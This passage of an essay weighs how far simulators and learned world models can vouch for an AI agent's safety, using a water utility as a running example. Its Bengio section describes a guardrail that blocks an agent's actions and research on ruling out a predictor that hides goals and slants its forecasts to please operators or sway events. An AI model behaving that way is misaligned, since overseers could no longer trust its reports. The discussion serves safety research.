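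The water agent's pressure limits, 20 and 100 pounds per square inch, would be fixed in code. The planner would reject any schedule that it predicted would break them, however much electricity the schedule saved. This is better than training an agent with rewards and hoping it has learned the rule.

Its weakness is that the planner applies the constraint to predicted pressures. If pressure must exceed 20 and the model predicts 45 when the true pressure will be 15, the plan passes. A hand-written simulator can make the same mistake, but an engineer can at least write the constraint directly in EPANET, where pressure is a named quantity. A JEPA's state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so developers must also train something to read the pressure from them. If the encoder keeps learning, the meaning of those numbers may change while the constraint stays the same. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which adds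 explicit checks of physical constraints to a learned world model, also concludes that useful visual predictions and reliable constraint checks are separate requirements. Pressure is an easy case because a gauge can supply the right answers for training, but no gauge measures whether a robot is treating a patient roughly.

The design is also unfinished. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's original hierarchical proposal as a blueprint without a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. Other researchers have since built versions that can plan, though Tech Times reported in June 2026 that current models were still brittle. AMI Labs names industrial process control among its intended applications, which would include controlling a water network.

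NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that partly addresses brittleness by adjusting during planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Such adjustment makes vetting harder because the model may change after engineers test it. They could vet the updating procedure instead, or freeze the model between tests and lose some of the benefit of adjustment.

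### Bengio's weighted theories

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has a different plan for making learned models safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. One part generates causal theories that could account for the data and weights each by its probability. Another part uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. Developers could use the system as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

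For an action $a$, data $D$ and theories $T_i$, the calculation is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T_i).$$

Suppose the water agent wants to start a large pump that feeds an old main. It gives 90 percent weight to the theory that the main is sound and has a 0.1 percent chance of bursting, and 10 percent to the theory that the main has corroded and has a 30 percent chance of bursting. The combined risk is about 3.1 percent. If the utility accepts at most 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the action. A planner that used only the most probable theory would have calculated a risk of 0.1 percent and started the pump. If an inspection then lowers the weight of the corrosion theory to 1 percent, the combined risk falls to about 0.4 percent and the agent can start the pump.

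This is what Bengio and colleagues mean when they say that uncertainty should prevent overconfident predictions. EPANET alone would have treated the main as intact. But in this example the guardrail stops accounting for corrosion once its weight falls below about 3 percent, which is reasonable only if the weight is right. A theory that the system never generates has no weight, so the guardrail cannot account for it.

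In the proposed rule's terms, this is CHECK with a learned model in place of the vetted simulator. The gap between the two camps is narrower here than with LeCun. Scientist AI's theories are statements in ordinary or formal language, so people could read the ones it offers, which puts it near level 2 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The neural network that approximates the sum would be much harder to inspect. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get round it, and no hand-written simulator is that capable.

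In July 2026, LawZero, the Montréal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The goal is to rule out a predictor that slants its answers to influence events. The main requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. If developers rewarded a demand forecaster for pleasing its operators, it might learn to forecast quiet evenings even when demand would be high. The system must also record "someone claimed X" separately from "X", so that it treats human statements as evidence and doesn't simply imitate them.

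They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite its guardrail, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them.

The theorem addresses hidden goals but not errors that arise without them. It measures safety against the best beliefs the data support ($P_n$), not against the real world ($P^*$). If no record mentions corrosion, a predictor with no hidden goal can predict that the main is safe, and the main can still burst. This guarantee therefore holds only relative to a model, as does the one from an audited simulator. The paper also specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm for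 that step.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and describes current research on agents built on the predictor. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

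### Hurricanes as a test

Weather forecasting is a good way to compare the two kinds of model, because both predict the same storms and everyone can see where each storm went. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve the equations of fluid motion and heat. Google DeepMind trained the model described in *WeatherNext* (2026) on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute without solving those equations. That speed lets forecasters look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 last year.

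The learned model was the most accurate at forecasting a storm's track, or path. Up to 6 September 2026, it beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 percent at five days, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It had also come first in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a path towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

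Its intensity forecasts were more ordinary. They were about as accurate as the official forecasts for the season, but the most accurate came from HCCA, which blends several models and corrects their biases as it goes. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted intensity less accurately than a simple average of past storms. In August its developers added a correction that cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 storms. They found and reduced the fault by comparing forecasts with storms, without needing to interpret the network's inner workings.

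The hurricane case therefore suggests that people can validate a model they cannot read. The Hurricane Center tested an opaque model against reality for a stated use and put it into service. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters use the model even though they are "a little uncomfortable" about not knowing why it is right.

The hurricane case is less helpful for deciding whether agents should plan with learned models. WeatherNext predicts what will happen if nobody interferes, and its forecasts don't affect the hurricane. The water agent's model has to predict what follows from each action, including actions that no operator has ever taken. Weather models are also scored after every storm, while burst mains are too infrequent for a utility to test its model as often. The AI weather models also relied on physics-based ones, which provided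 the baseline on which developers trained them, according to Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center in an AFP report that eNCA carried as *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

### What an unreadable model costs

Lowry told Meszaros about the AI models, "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong." Google DeepMind's model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models use, and the company calls the reason for its model's accuracy an open research question. Not knowing why the models succeed or fail makes it hard to predict where the method will stop working.

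Dalrymple and colleagues can accept the hurricane results without changing their position. They objected that black-box simulators are overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and a lower average error doesn't answer that objection. The utility's safety specification covers the rare hour when the hospital loses pressure, and a model with a lower average error can still make larger errors in its worst hour. An average also doesn't show how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest overall track error, but its forecasts kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

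But the conventional models also made large errors, even though meteorologists could inspect their physical equations. Those models predicted that Isaias would head towards the wrong state.

The case for a simulator that people can read is still strong when an action is new, such as closing a valve that nobody has closed in thirty years. EPANET, which simulates water networks, can make a reasonable prediction there because water is conserved whichever valves are shut, and an engineer can check that the model includes the right pipes.

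This suggests that the utility could learn its demand forecasts and audit its pipe model. Like the weather, demand mostly doesn't depend on what the pumps do, and the utility can score its forecasts every hour. The pipes respond directly to the agent, and people know the equations that govern them. This split wouldn't satisfy STRICT, because the plan would depend on a model that people haven't read. It could still satisfy CHECK if the simulator tested each plan against a wide range of demand as well as the learned forecast. The pumps do have some effect on demand, because customers draw less water when the pressure drops, so a bad pumping decision can change the demand that the forecaster learns from.

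## The case for treating simulation as one piece of evidence

A utility that learns its demand forecasts and audits its pipe model still depends on two models, and either could be wrong at a critical moment. The third camp therefore argues that an agent may train, plan or check its actions in simulation wherever that helps, but that the town's safety should rest on several kinds of evidence that don't all come from one model.

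### What goes into a safety case

Engineers often organise such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Victor (2021), in slides about the driverless-taxi company Waymo, divides one into a goal, a logical argument that breaks the goal into smaller claims, and evidence for those claims. The town's goal might be that the agent can run the pumps all winter without leaving the hospital short of water. Its safety case could include these claims:

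| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's schedules keep the hospital above 20 pounds per square inch | Thousands of EPANET runs with different demands | A surge or burst that nobody included |
| EPANET predicts the hospital's pressure closely enough | Gauge readings from trial pump changes at night | A main that has corroded since the trial |
| Operators take over in time if the pressure falls | Unannounced drills | An alarm that relies on a faulty gauge |
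| The hospital can last four hours on its own tank | An inspection of the tank | A valve left shut after maintenance |

Simulation is the evidence for only the first claim. If EPANET is wrong about a corroded main, the first two claims may fail together, but the hospital still has its tank. Proponents of vetted models would want a backup too, and ARIA's original plan included one. But they calculate their guarantee inside the model, whereas a safety case can count the protection from a tank that works even when the model is wrong.

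Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the simulator passes one dangerous schedule in 10, and the operators miss one pressure drop in 100. If these failures are independent, about one dangerous schedule in 1,000 gets past both. If both depend on the same faulty gauge, one in 100 could get past, and the simulator would add no protection. Independence is therefore another assumption the utility has to check.

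Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases new driving software. Simulation contributes to several of them. To predict the collision rate, for example, engineers combine real collisions and near misses with simulations of how such events could have turned out differently. Other criteria cover matters that a traffic simulator would barely address, such as cyberattacks. According to the paper, no single method can cover all the risks with enough confidence.

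This approach has a drawback that proofs avoid. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so people have to weigh the evidence and decide. The paper sets no pass marks, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case. A regulator who is given a certificate can at least ask for a smaller $p$, but a committee's overall judgement is harder to challenge, especially when the committee works for the company that wants to release the product.

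A safety case can also contain proofs. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses formal verification as evidence during design and operation, and when the system changes. The disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues is over how much a proof about a model can establish.

### Does a proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* hasn't solved the problem of showing that an AI is safe ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen, but he still wants formal verification as one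 method among several.

He is right that the proof leaves this work undone, but it can still help by replacing the original question with one that is easier to test. For the toy tank, the proof replaced "Will this policy ever drain the tank?" with "Does the town ever draw more than 120 cubic metres an hour?", which a flow meter can help answer. For an agent that writes political messages, the new question might be whether a model of the electorate is accurate, which is at least as hard to answer as the original. Threat modelling doesn't avoid this difficulty either, since people can only assess the threats they think of.

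*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives reasons to expect the new question to be hard. One is that a proof works on symbols, and sciences such as biology don't have a complete set of rules that anyone could write in symbols. Even where proofs succeed, they may cover only a small part of the risk. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk for Mars missions.

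Dickson also argues that the data on initial conditions are missing. A simulation with perfect rules still has to start from the right state, and modelling a person would require an enormous amount of measurement. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. The town has a milder version of the problem, because nobody knows the condition of every main or the position of every valve. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the real machine matches the one in the proof. Similarly, a utility's drawings can differ from what is in the ground.

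Part of Dickson's criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. He says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0 percent, but the framework Dalrymple and colleagues propose lets people choose an acceptable probability. In the discussion that followed, Dickson answered that a machine with even a 1 percent chance of making a bioweapon would be of little interest. That is fair for bioweapons, but a town could reasonably accept a small chance of low pressure. Dickson also doubted, in August 2024, that AI would improve the modelling soon enough, but AI has since advanced faster than even Dalrymple expected.

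### How well the replies work

Steve Omohundro, who along with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued for "provably safe" systems, replied to Dickson that physicists already have the rules. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for every experiment at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, away from black holes and the early universe. Chemical bonds are well within that range, at less than 10 electronvolts.

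This answers the objection about missing rules only in principle, because nobody can work out how a water main corrodes by starting from quarks. Another participant replied that engineers mostly rely on approximations built from measurements of the thing they care about, and use different approximations for different problems. The laws of physics also can't supply missing data, such as which valve a contractor left shut.

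Omohundro's better argument is that people can design systems to be checkable. A DNA synthesiser can refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a regulator, and engineers can try to prove that the refusal works without predicting what a virus will do in a human body. This avoids most of the biological problems Dickson raises, although the regulator still has to know which sequences to sign. The utility could use the same approach in a new pumping station, for example by making it impossible for two large pumps to start at once, but it can't redesign sixty-year-old mains or control how residents behave.

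Omohundro also brought up the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Another participant asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A proof from basic physics would be impossible, and one from a circuit diagram would be trivial because circuit diagrams assume that power sources never fail. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures and can only bound their probability. He also expected that people would have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. The third camp recommends something similar, though Omohundro regards every unproven part as a potential vulnerability.

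A defender of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argued in the discussion of the paper that a guarantee doesn't require a fully accurate model. Cryptographers and the engineers who verify aircraft controllers get useful guarantees without one. A run-time monitor can also switch the system to a safe mode when the model looks wrong.

This is the most effective reply to Dickson's objection about initial conditions, because a proof can cover a whole range of starting states. The toy tank's certificate holds for any level above 200 cubic metres, so nobody needs to know the exact level. But a proof answers only half of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because somebody must still show that the model's errors stay within the allowance and that the monitor will detect larger errors in time. The monitor helps because it brings in evidence from outside the model, as the third camp asks. There also has to be a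 safe mode to switch to. A car can often pull over, but the utility can't make the town safe by turning off the pumps.

### Keeping track of assumptions

If the guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, somebody has to notice when they stop being true. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that this work continues throughout a system's life, from the first requirements to daily operation. She distinguishes prediction from assurance, which is justified confidence that the system will stay acceptably safe. She worries that the simulator, the planner, the run-time monitor and the safety case may each be based on different assumptions about the system's limits.

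This could happen to the toy tank. Suppose the engineers' proof assumes that the town draws at most 120 cubic metres an hour. A year later, a contractor sets the demand alarm to 180 to stop false alarms, because nobody recorded that the alarm was meant to detect demand above the proof's limit. One evening the town draws 170, and the tank drains even with the pump running, without setting off the alarm.

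To prevent this, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a causal model, readable by people and checkable by machines, that states the conditions under which a system can operate safely. This is very similar to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a world model. The third camp is more inclined to plan for the model's failure. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expect some operating assumptions to prove false in use and want engineers to monitor them throughout.

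### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's figures, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. The figures for serious injuries imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Few companies can be checked this way. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

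This is strong evidence about common kinds of crash, and better than any simulator could have provided. The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It was the second pause of the year. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo had already recalled about 4,000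 cars after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones. The company made changes and began restoring freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Nobody could have predicted this from the crash rates. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82 percent figure doesn't apply to them. The company also says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and driving through a closure without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. Operating the cars did reveal the problem, but only because people recorded the incursions, not only crashes. A utility that counts only the hours when the hospital lost pressure would miss the same kind of warning.

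The incident also shows why a rate per mile can mislead when many cars run the same software. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closure. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions could affect much of the fleet on the day those conditions arise.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on older versions. Suppose the latest version has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, so a version no safer than they are would have about a 12 percent chance of having none. A single version's record is even weaker evidence about rarer events, such as a crash that kills several people.

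Simulation is most useful for rare events, because engineers can stage them as often as they like. Favarò and colleagues also describe tracking how quickly Waymo discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. If engineers keep finding them, their list is probably far from complete. The utility could do the same with simulated bursts, but it can't let the hospital lose water to check whether the simulations were right. Even a safety case with many kinds of evidence therefore relies most on the simulator for events where its accuracy is hardest to check in real operation.

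## How engineers decide that a simulator can be trusted

Makers of medical implants have the same problem as the utility. They can't wait for stents to break inside patients to find out whether a simulation of metal fatigue was right, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to trust it. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a way to decide. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Together they describe in some detail what it takes to vet a simulator, which STRICT and CHECK both assume somebody can do.

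### What the simulator is for

Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the agency, explained the method's nine steps to device makers in FDA's webinar of the same title (2024). The method starts with a narrow question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question for a metal implant is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. The utility might ask whether pressure at the hospital will stay above 20 pounds per square inch (psi) for 24 hours if the agent's next pump schedule goes ahead.

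Engineers then write down the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. For the town, EPANET would use the current tank levels and a demand forecast to calculate the lowest pressure at the hospital. Engineers also have to list any other evidence that bears on the question. As *In silico trials* points out, experiments could often answer the same question, so engineers have to say how much of the answer will come from the model.

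The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and somebody gets hurt. Model risk combines how much the decision relies on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Pathmanathan stressed that the second factor does not depend on the model. For example, leaving a hospital without water is serious however good EPANET is.

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers two uses of one simulation of the metal plates that surgeons put on broken ribs. In the first, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In the second, engineers also bend real plates on a test bench, and the decision rests mainly on those tests. The simulation needs much less support in the second case, even though its equations are the same.

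Under the STRICT reading of the proposed rule, the simulator both produces the plan and predicts that the plan is safe, so its influence is about as high as it can be. Under CHECK, its influence depends on what else could stop a bad command. If the hospital has its own tank and the operators have a working alarm, the utility can accept a weaker simulator. The medical engineers' standard lowers the demands on a model when there is independent protection, which is part of what the third camp argues.

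### Goals and evidence

The required rigour rises with model risk. For each aspect of the evidence, engineers list possible levels of effort and choose one. In the webinar's example, they could test a single sample, several samples, or enough for proper statistics, and a medium risk might justify the middle option. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the aspects that V&V 40 covers, including bugs, numerical error, user mistakes, the model's form and inputs, the test conditions, and applicability, which is how relevant the tests are to the intended use.

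Pathmanathan's slides (2024) give eight kinds of evidence. A water utility could collect something like this under each:

| Kind of evidence | What the utility could collect |
|---|---|
| Code verification | EPANET's results for small networks that an engineer can solve by hand |
| Calibration | Pipe roughness adjusted until last winter's pressures fit |
| Bench tests | Friction and pump output measured on a rig |
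| Tests in the living system | Pressures on nights when crews open hydrants, kept separate from the calibration data |
| Population-based validation | The spread of pressures across many modelled districts, set against the real spread |
| Emergent behaviour | A known evening dip that the model reproduces although nobody built it in |
| Plausibility | The engineers' reasons for each equation and assumption |
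| Numerical error and uncertainty in the conditions of use | The same schedule run in five-minute steps, and again with 10 percent more demand |

The FDA recommends evidence about a model's code, its numerical error, and whether it can reproduce the real world. The agency broadened its list of evidence because the V&V 40 standard tacitly assumes that engineers can run well-controlled bench tests, which is possible for a stent but not for a patient or a town.

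Before collecting evidence, the engineers explain in writing why it would be enough to justify trusting the simulator if the results came out as expected. The FDA encourages companies to ask for its comments on this plan. Writing the plan down also makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

Suppose the utility's plan allows EPANET to overestimate the hospital's pressure by at most 5 psi. On each of six nights, crews open 15 hydrants in turn and compare the predicted pressure with the gauge reading. The largest overestimate is 4 psi, which is within the allowance. The utility then requires a predicted minimum of 25 psi rather than 20, to leave room for the permitted error. A schedule with a predicted minimum of 31 psi passes, but one with 23 psi fails because a 5 psi overestimate would mean the real pressure was below 20.

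If the 90 readings were independent, the utility could say with 95 percent confidence that the error exceeds 5 psi in no more than about 3 percent of comparable cases. But readings from one night share the same demand and the same forgotten valves. If those cause the errors, the utility effectively has six observations, one per night, and that limit rises from 3 percent to 39 percent. A report that mentioned only the 90 readings would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about how strong the evidence is.

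After the tests, the engineers judge adequacy again, using the actual results. They consider whether they tested everything relevant, how close the predictions come to the safety threshold, and whether a missed goal matters. They have no formula for this judgment. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser on the webinar's panel, said that even V&V 40 doesn't put a number on the final credibility, and that the decision is often a matter of justification. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists the lack of decision-making frameworks for overall credibility among the field's gaps.

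Someone at the webinar asked whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in the highest-risk class. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team, said it could in theory, but he expected it to be quite challenging in practice because the model's influence on the decision would be at its maximum. Under STRICT, the simulator would have that same maximum influence on the water agent's decisions every hour.

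### Where machine learning falls

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics, mechanisms or other first principles, but not standalone machine learning. For models that combine the two, Pathmanathan recommended separating the parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and using the agency's other resources for the rest. If the town forecasts demand with machine learning and audits its pipe model, the guidance applies only to the pipe model.

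Despite the exclusion, learned models may still be trustworthy. In FDA's separate draft advice for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, the assessment also ends with a judgment of whether a model is adequate for its context of use. The draft adds a section on keeping the model credible over its life. An engineer can check EPANET's code against the equations for pipe flow, but a neural network trained on pump logs lacks this kind of evidence because it has no such equations behind it. Its owners must rely more on tests against the real world, which are scarcest for the events that matter most.

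### Flight simulators and driverless cars

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specifies in advance much of what FDA leaves to judgement. Under Part 60 of the US aviation regulations, it qualifies full flight simulators at four levels. In a simulator at the highest level, D, an experienced airline pilot can complete training for a new type of aircraft without flying the real one. To get a simulator qualified, its operator runs a list of manoeuvres in it and compares the results with recordings from an instrumented aircraft. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed has to match within 3 knots and the rate of climb within 5 percent or 100 feet per minute. The operator repeats such tests every year because simulators change over time.

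The tolerances work well where flight-test data exist. For a long time there were few data beyond the stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, because stalling an airliner deeply is dangerous. In 2009 a Colgan Air crew reacted wrongly to a stall near Buffalo, and 50 people died. US law later required more realistic stall training, and in 2016 the FAA amended its simulator rules to match. The rules now distinguish between conditions supported by flight tests, conditions supported by wind tunnels or analysis, and conditions that are only extrapolated. The instructor must be able to see when the simulated aircraft leaves the validated range. For the stall itself, the FAA also relies on the judgement of pilots who know how the aircraft behaves in a stall.

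That display would be useful to the water utility, and it takes little work to make once somebody has recorded where the tests were. But the comparison with flight simulators makes simulators look more trustworthy than it should in one respect. A flight simulator trains a pilot, who then flies a real aircraft with real instruments and another pilot in the next seat, without first checking each control movement in the simulator.

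Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an authority may use simulation, track tests and road tests to approve a fully automated vehicle, but it may not approve one based on computer simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that suit the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. These include a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, and temporary changes to the road such as maintenance work.

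The same regulation has a long annex on assessing whether the simulator can be trusted. The manufacturer must look for errors in the code, identify which inputs most affect the results, compare the results with reality, and add safety margins for the remaining uncertainty. It must also keep every version of the software that produced evidence for approval. The authority can run its own physical tests, and the assessment ends by defining an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the tool.

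But there is no fixed tolerance like the 3 knots. The manufacturer chooses how closely the simulation has to match reality and justifies its choice. The annex also expects the validation scenarios to be good enough that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios that weren't tested. No finite set of tests can establish that. Physics can make it likely in some cases, such as braking distance on a surface somewhat wetter than the ones tested, but somebody has to make that argument for each case.

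In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for cars that park themselves, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h. It left the simulator annex unchanged. Starting with slow cars in car parks makes sense if one doubts how far the simulators can be trusted elsewhere.

A newer United Nations regulation would apply more widely, though perhaps not more strictly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require virtual test tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" and manufacturers to use simulation, tracks and real roads. The regulation, No. 185, is still a draft, although the article said it was expected to take effect in about a month.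 In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, so the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, which would each decide through their own procedures how much of it to adopt (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A late proposal for that text, made in June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). When officials discussed letting simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle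 rules, they did not settle how to set credibility levels and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to decide whether the shuttle could return safely. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, one of their main tools was Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. NASA normally used it for small debris, such as bits of ice.

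The largest piece in the tests Crater was based on had a volume of about 3 cubic inches. In their briefing, the engineers put the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as much. Crater predicted that the foam could go through a tile. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in the earlier tests and didn't account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, they used a formula based on ice impacts. They concluded that the damage didn't threaten the flight.

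Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a leading-edge panel at about 530 miles an hour. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

Crater was a reasonable model for the job it was built for. In V&V 40's terms, the context of use had changed, so the old tests no longer applied. The engineers had also learned that Crater errs on the safe side within the tested range, and they assumed the same for a case far outside it. The model had too much influence because managers turned down requests for pictures of the wing in orbit.

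This case is awkward for supporters of vetted models because the briefing did state that the flight condition was well outside the test database. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that an explicit model has the advantage of putting its assumptions in writing, but here the right people had the warning in writing and it made no difference. A rule against drawing conclusions from a model outside its tested range might have helped, if it had also forced NASA to look for other evidence.

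### A grid model that was wrong in ordinary use

On 10 August 1996, several power lines in the north-western United States sagged into trees and failed, and generators then dropped out. Power began to swing back and forth between the Pacific Northwest and California about once every four seconds, and the swings grew. The western grid broke into four separate sections, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

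When engineers ran the same sequence of events in their standard planning model, the swings died away and the grid stayed up. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) got the simulation to behave like the real grid only after changing how it represented several things, including customers' demand, the controls of a long direct-current line, and the governors that adjust turbines when the grid's frequency changes.

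This failure is harder to dismiss than Columbia's because experts had built the grid model, used it for years, and were applying it to the sort of question it was meant for. They could read every equation, but some of the assumptions about equipment were wrong, and ordinary operation hadn't exposed them. *A New Thermal Governor Modeling Approach in the WECC* (Pereira, Undrill and colleagues, 2003) describes tests in which engineers deliberately tripped generators. The turbines gave only about 40 percent of the response that the models predicted, because many plants had controls that overrode the governors. The models had the physics of the turbines right but left out how people had set up the plants.

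Readability did help after the blackout, because the model had separate parts for governors, lines and demand, and engineers could work out which ones to change. But adjusting a model until it fits one blackout only calibrates it to that blackout. Engineers can't tell whether it has improved until they compare its predictions with the next one.

The power industry has again found that its models can fail to predict how equipment behaves. Solar, wind and battery plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose reaction to a disturbance depends heavily on software settings. In a series of disturbances beginning in 2016, such plants unexpectedly cut about 15,000 megawatts of output in total. Planning studies hadn't predicted the losses, and the models often failed to reproduce them even afterwards. In May 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC),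 which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert at its highest level about how these plants perform and how their owners model them. NERC treated this as a systemic problem and told owners and planners to improve the models and check them against the installed equipment.

The National Academies found a similar pattern across engineering. Methods for assessing fidelity are mathematically mature for some models, such as equations that describe a single component or involve a single science, but less mature for empirical models and systems of many interacting parts. EPANET on its own is relatively easy to assess. It is harder to assess when joined to pump controllers, a demand forecaster and operators with their own habits. A utility that validates each part separately may still miss how the parts interact, as the grid's planners did.

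The committee also said that research is needed on how to validate models outside the tested conditions and how to keep validating them as the real system changes. It found no common standards for reporting such checks when models use machine learning. Trusted high-fidelity models are often too slow to support decisions. In its National Academies briefing, the committee says that making digital twins fit for purpose is currently intractable for many potential uses.

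### Can a model of an open system be valid?

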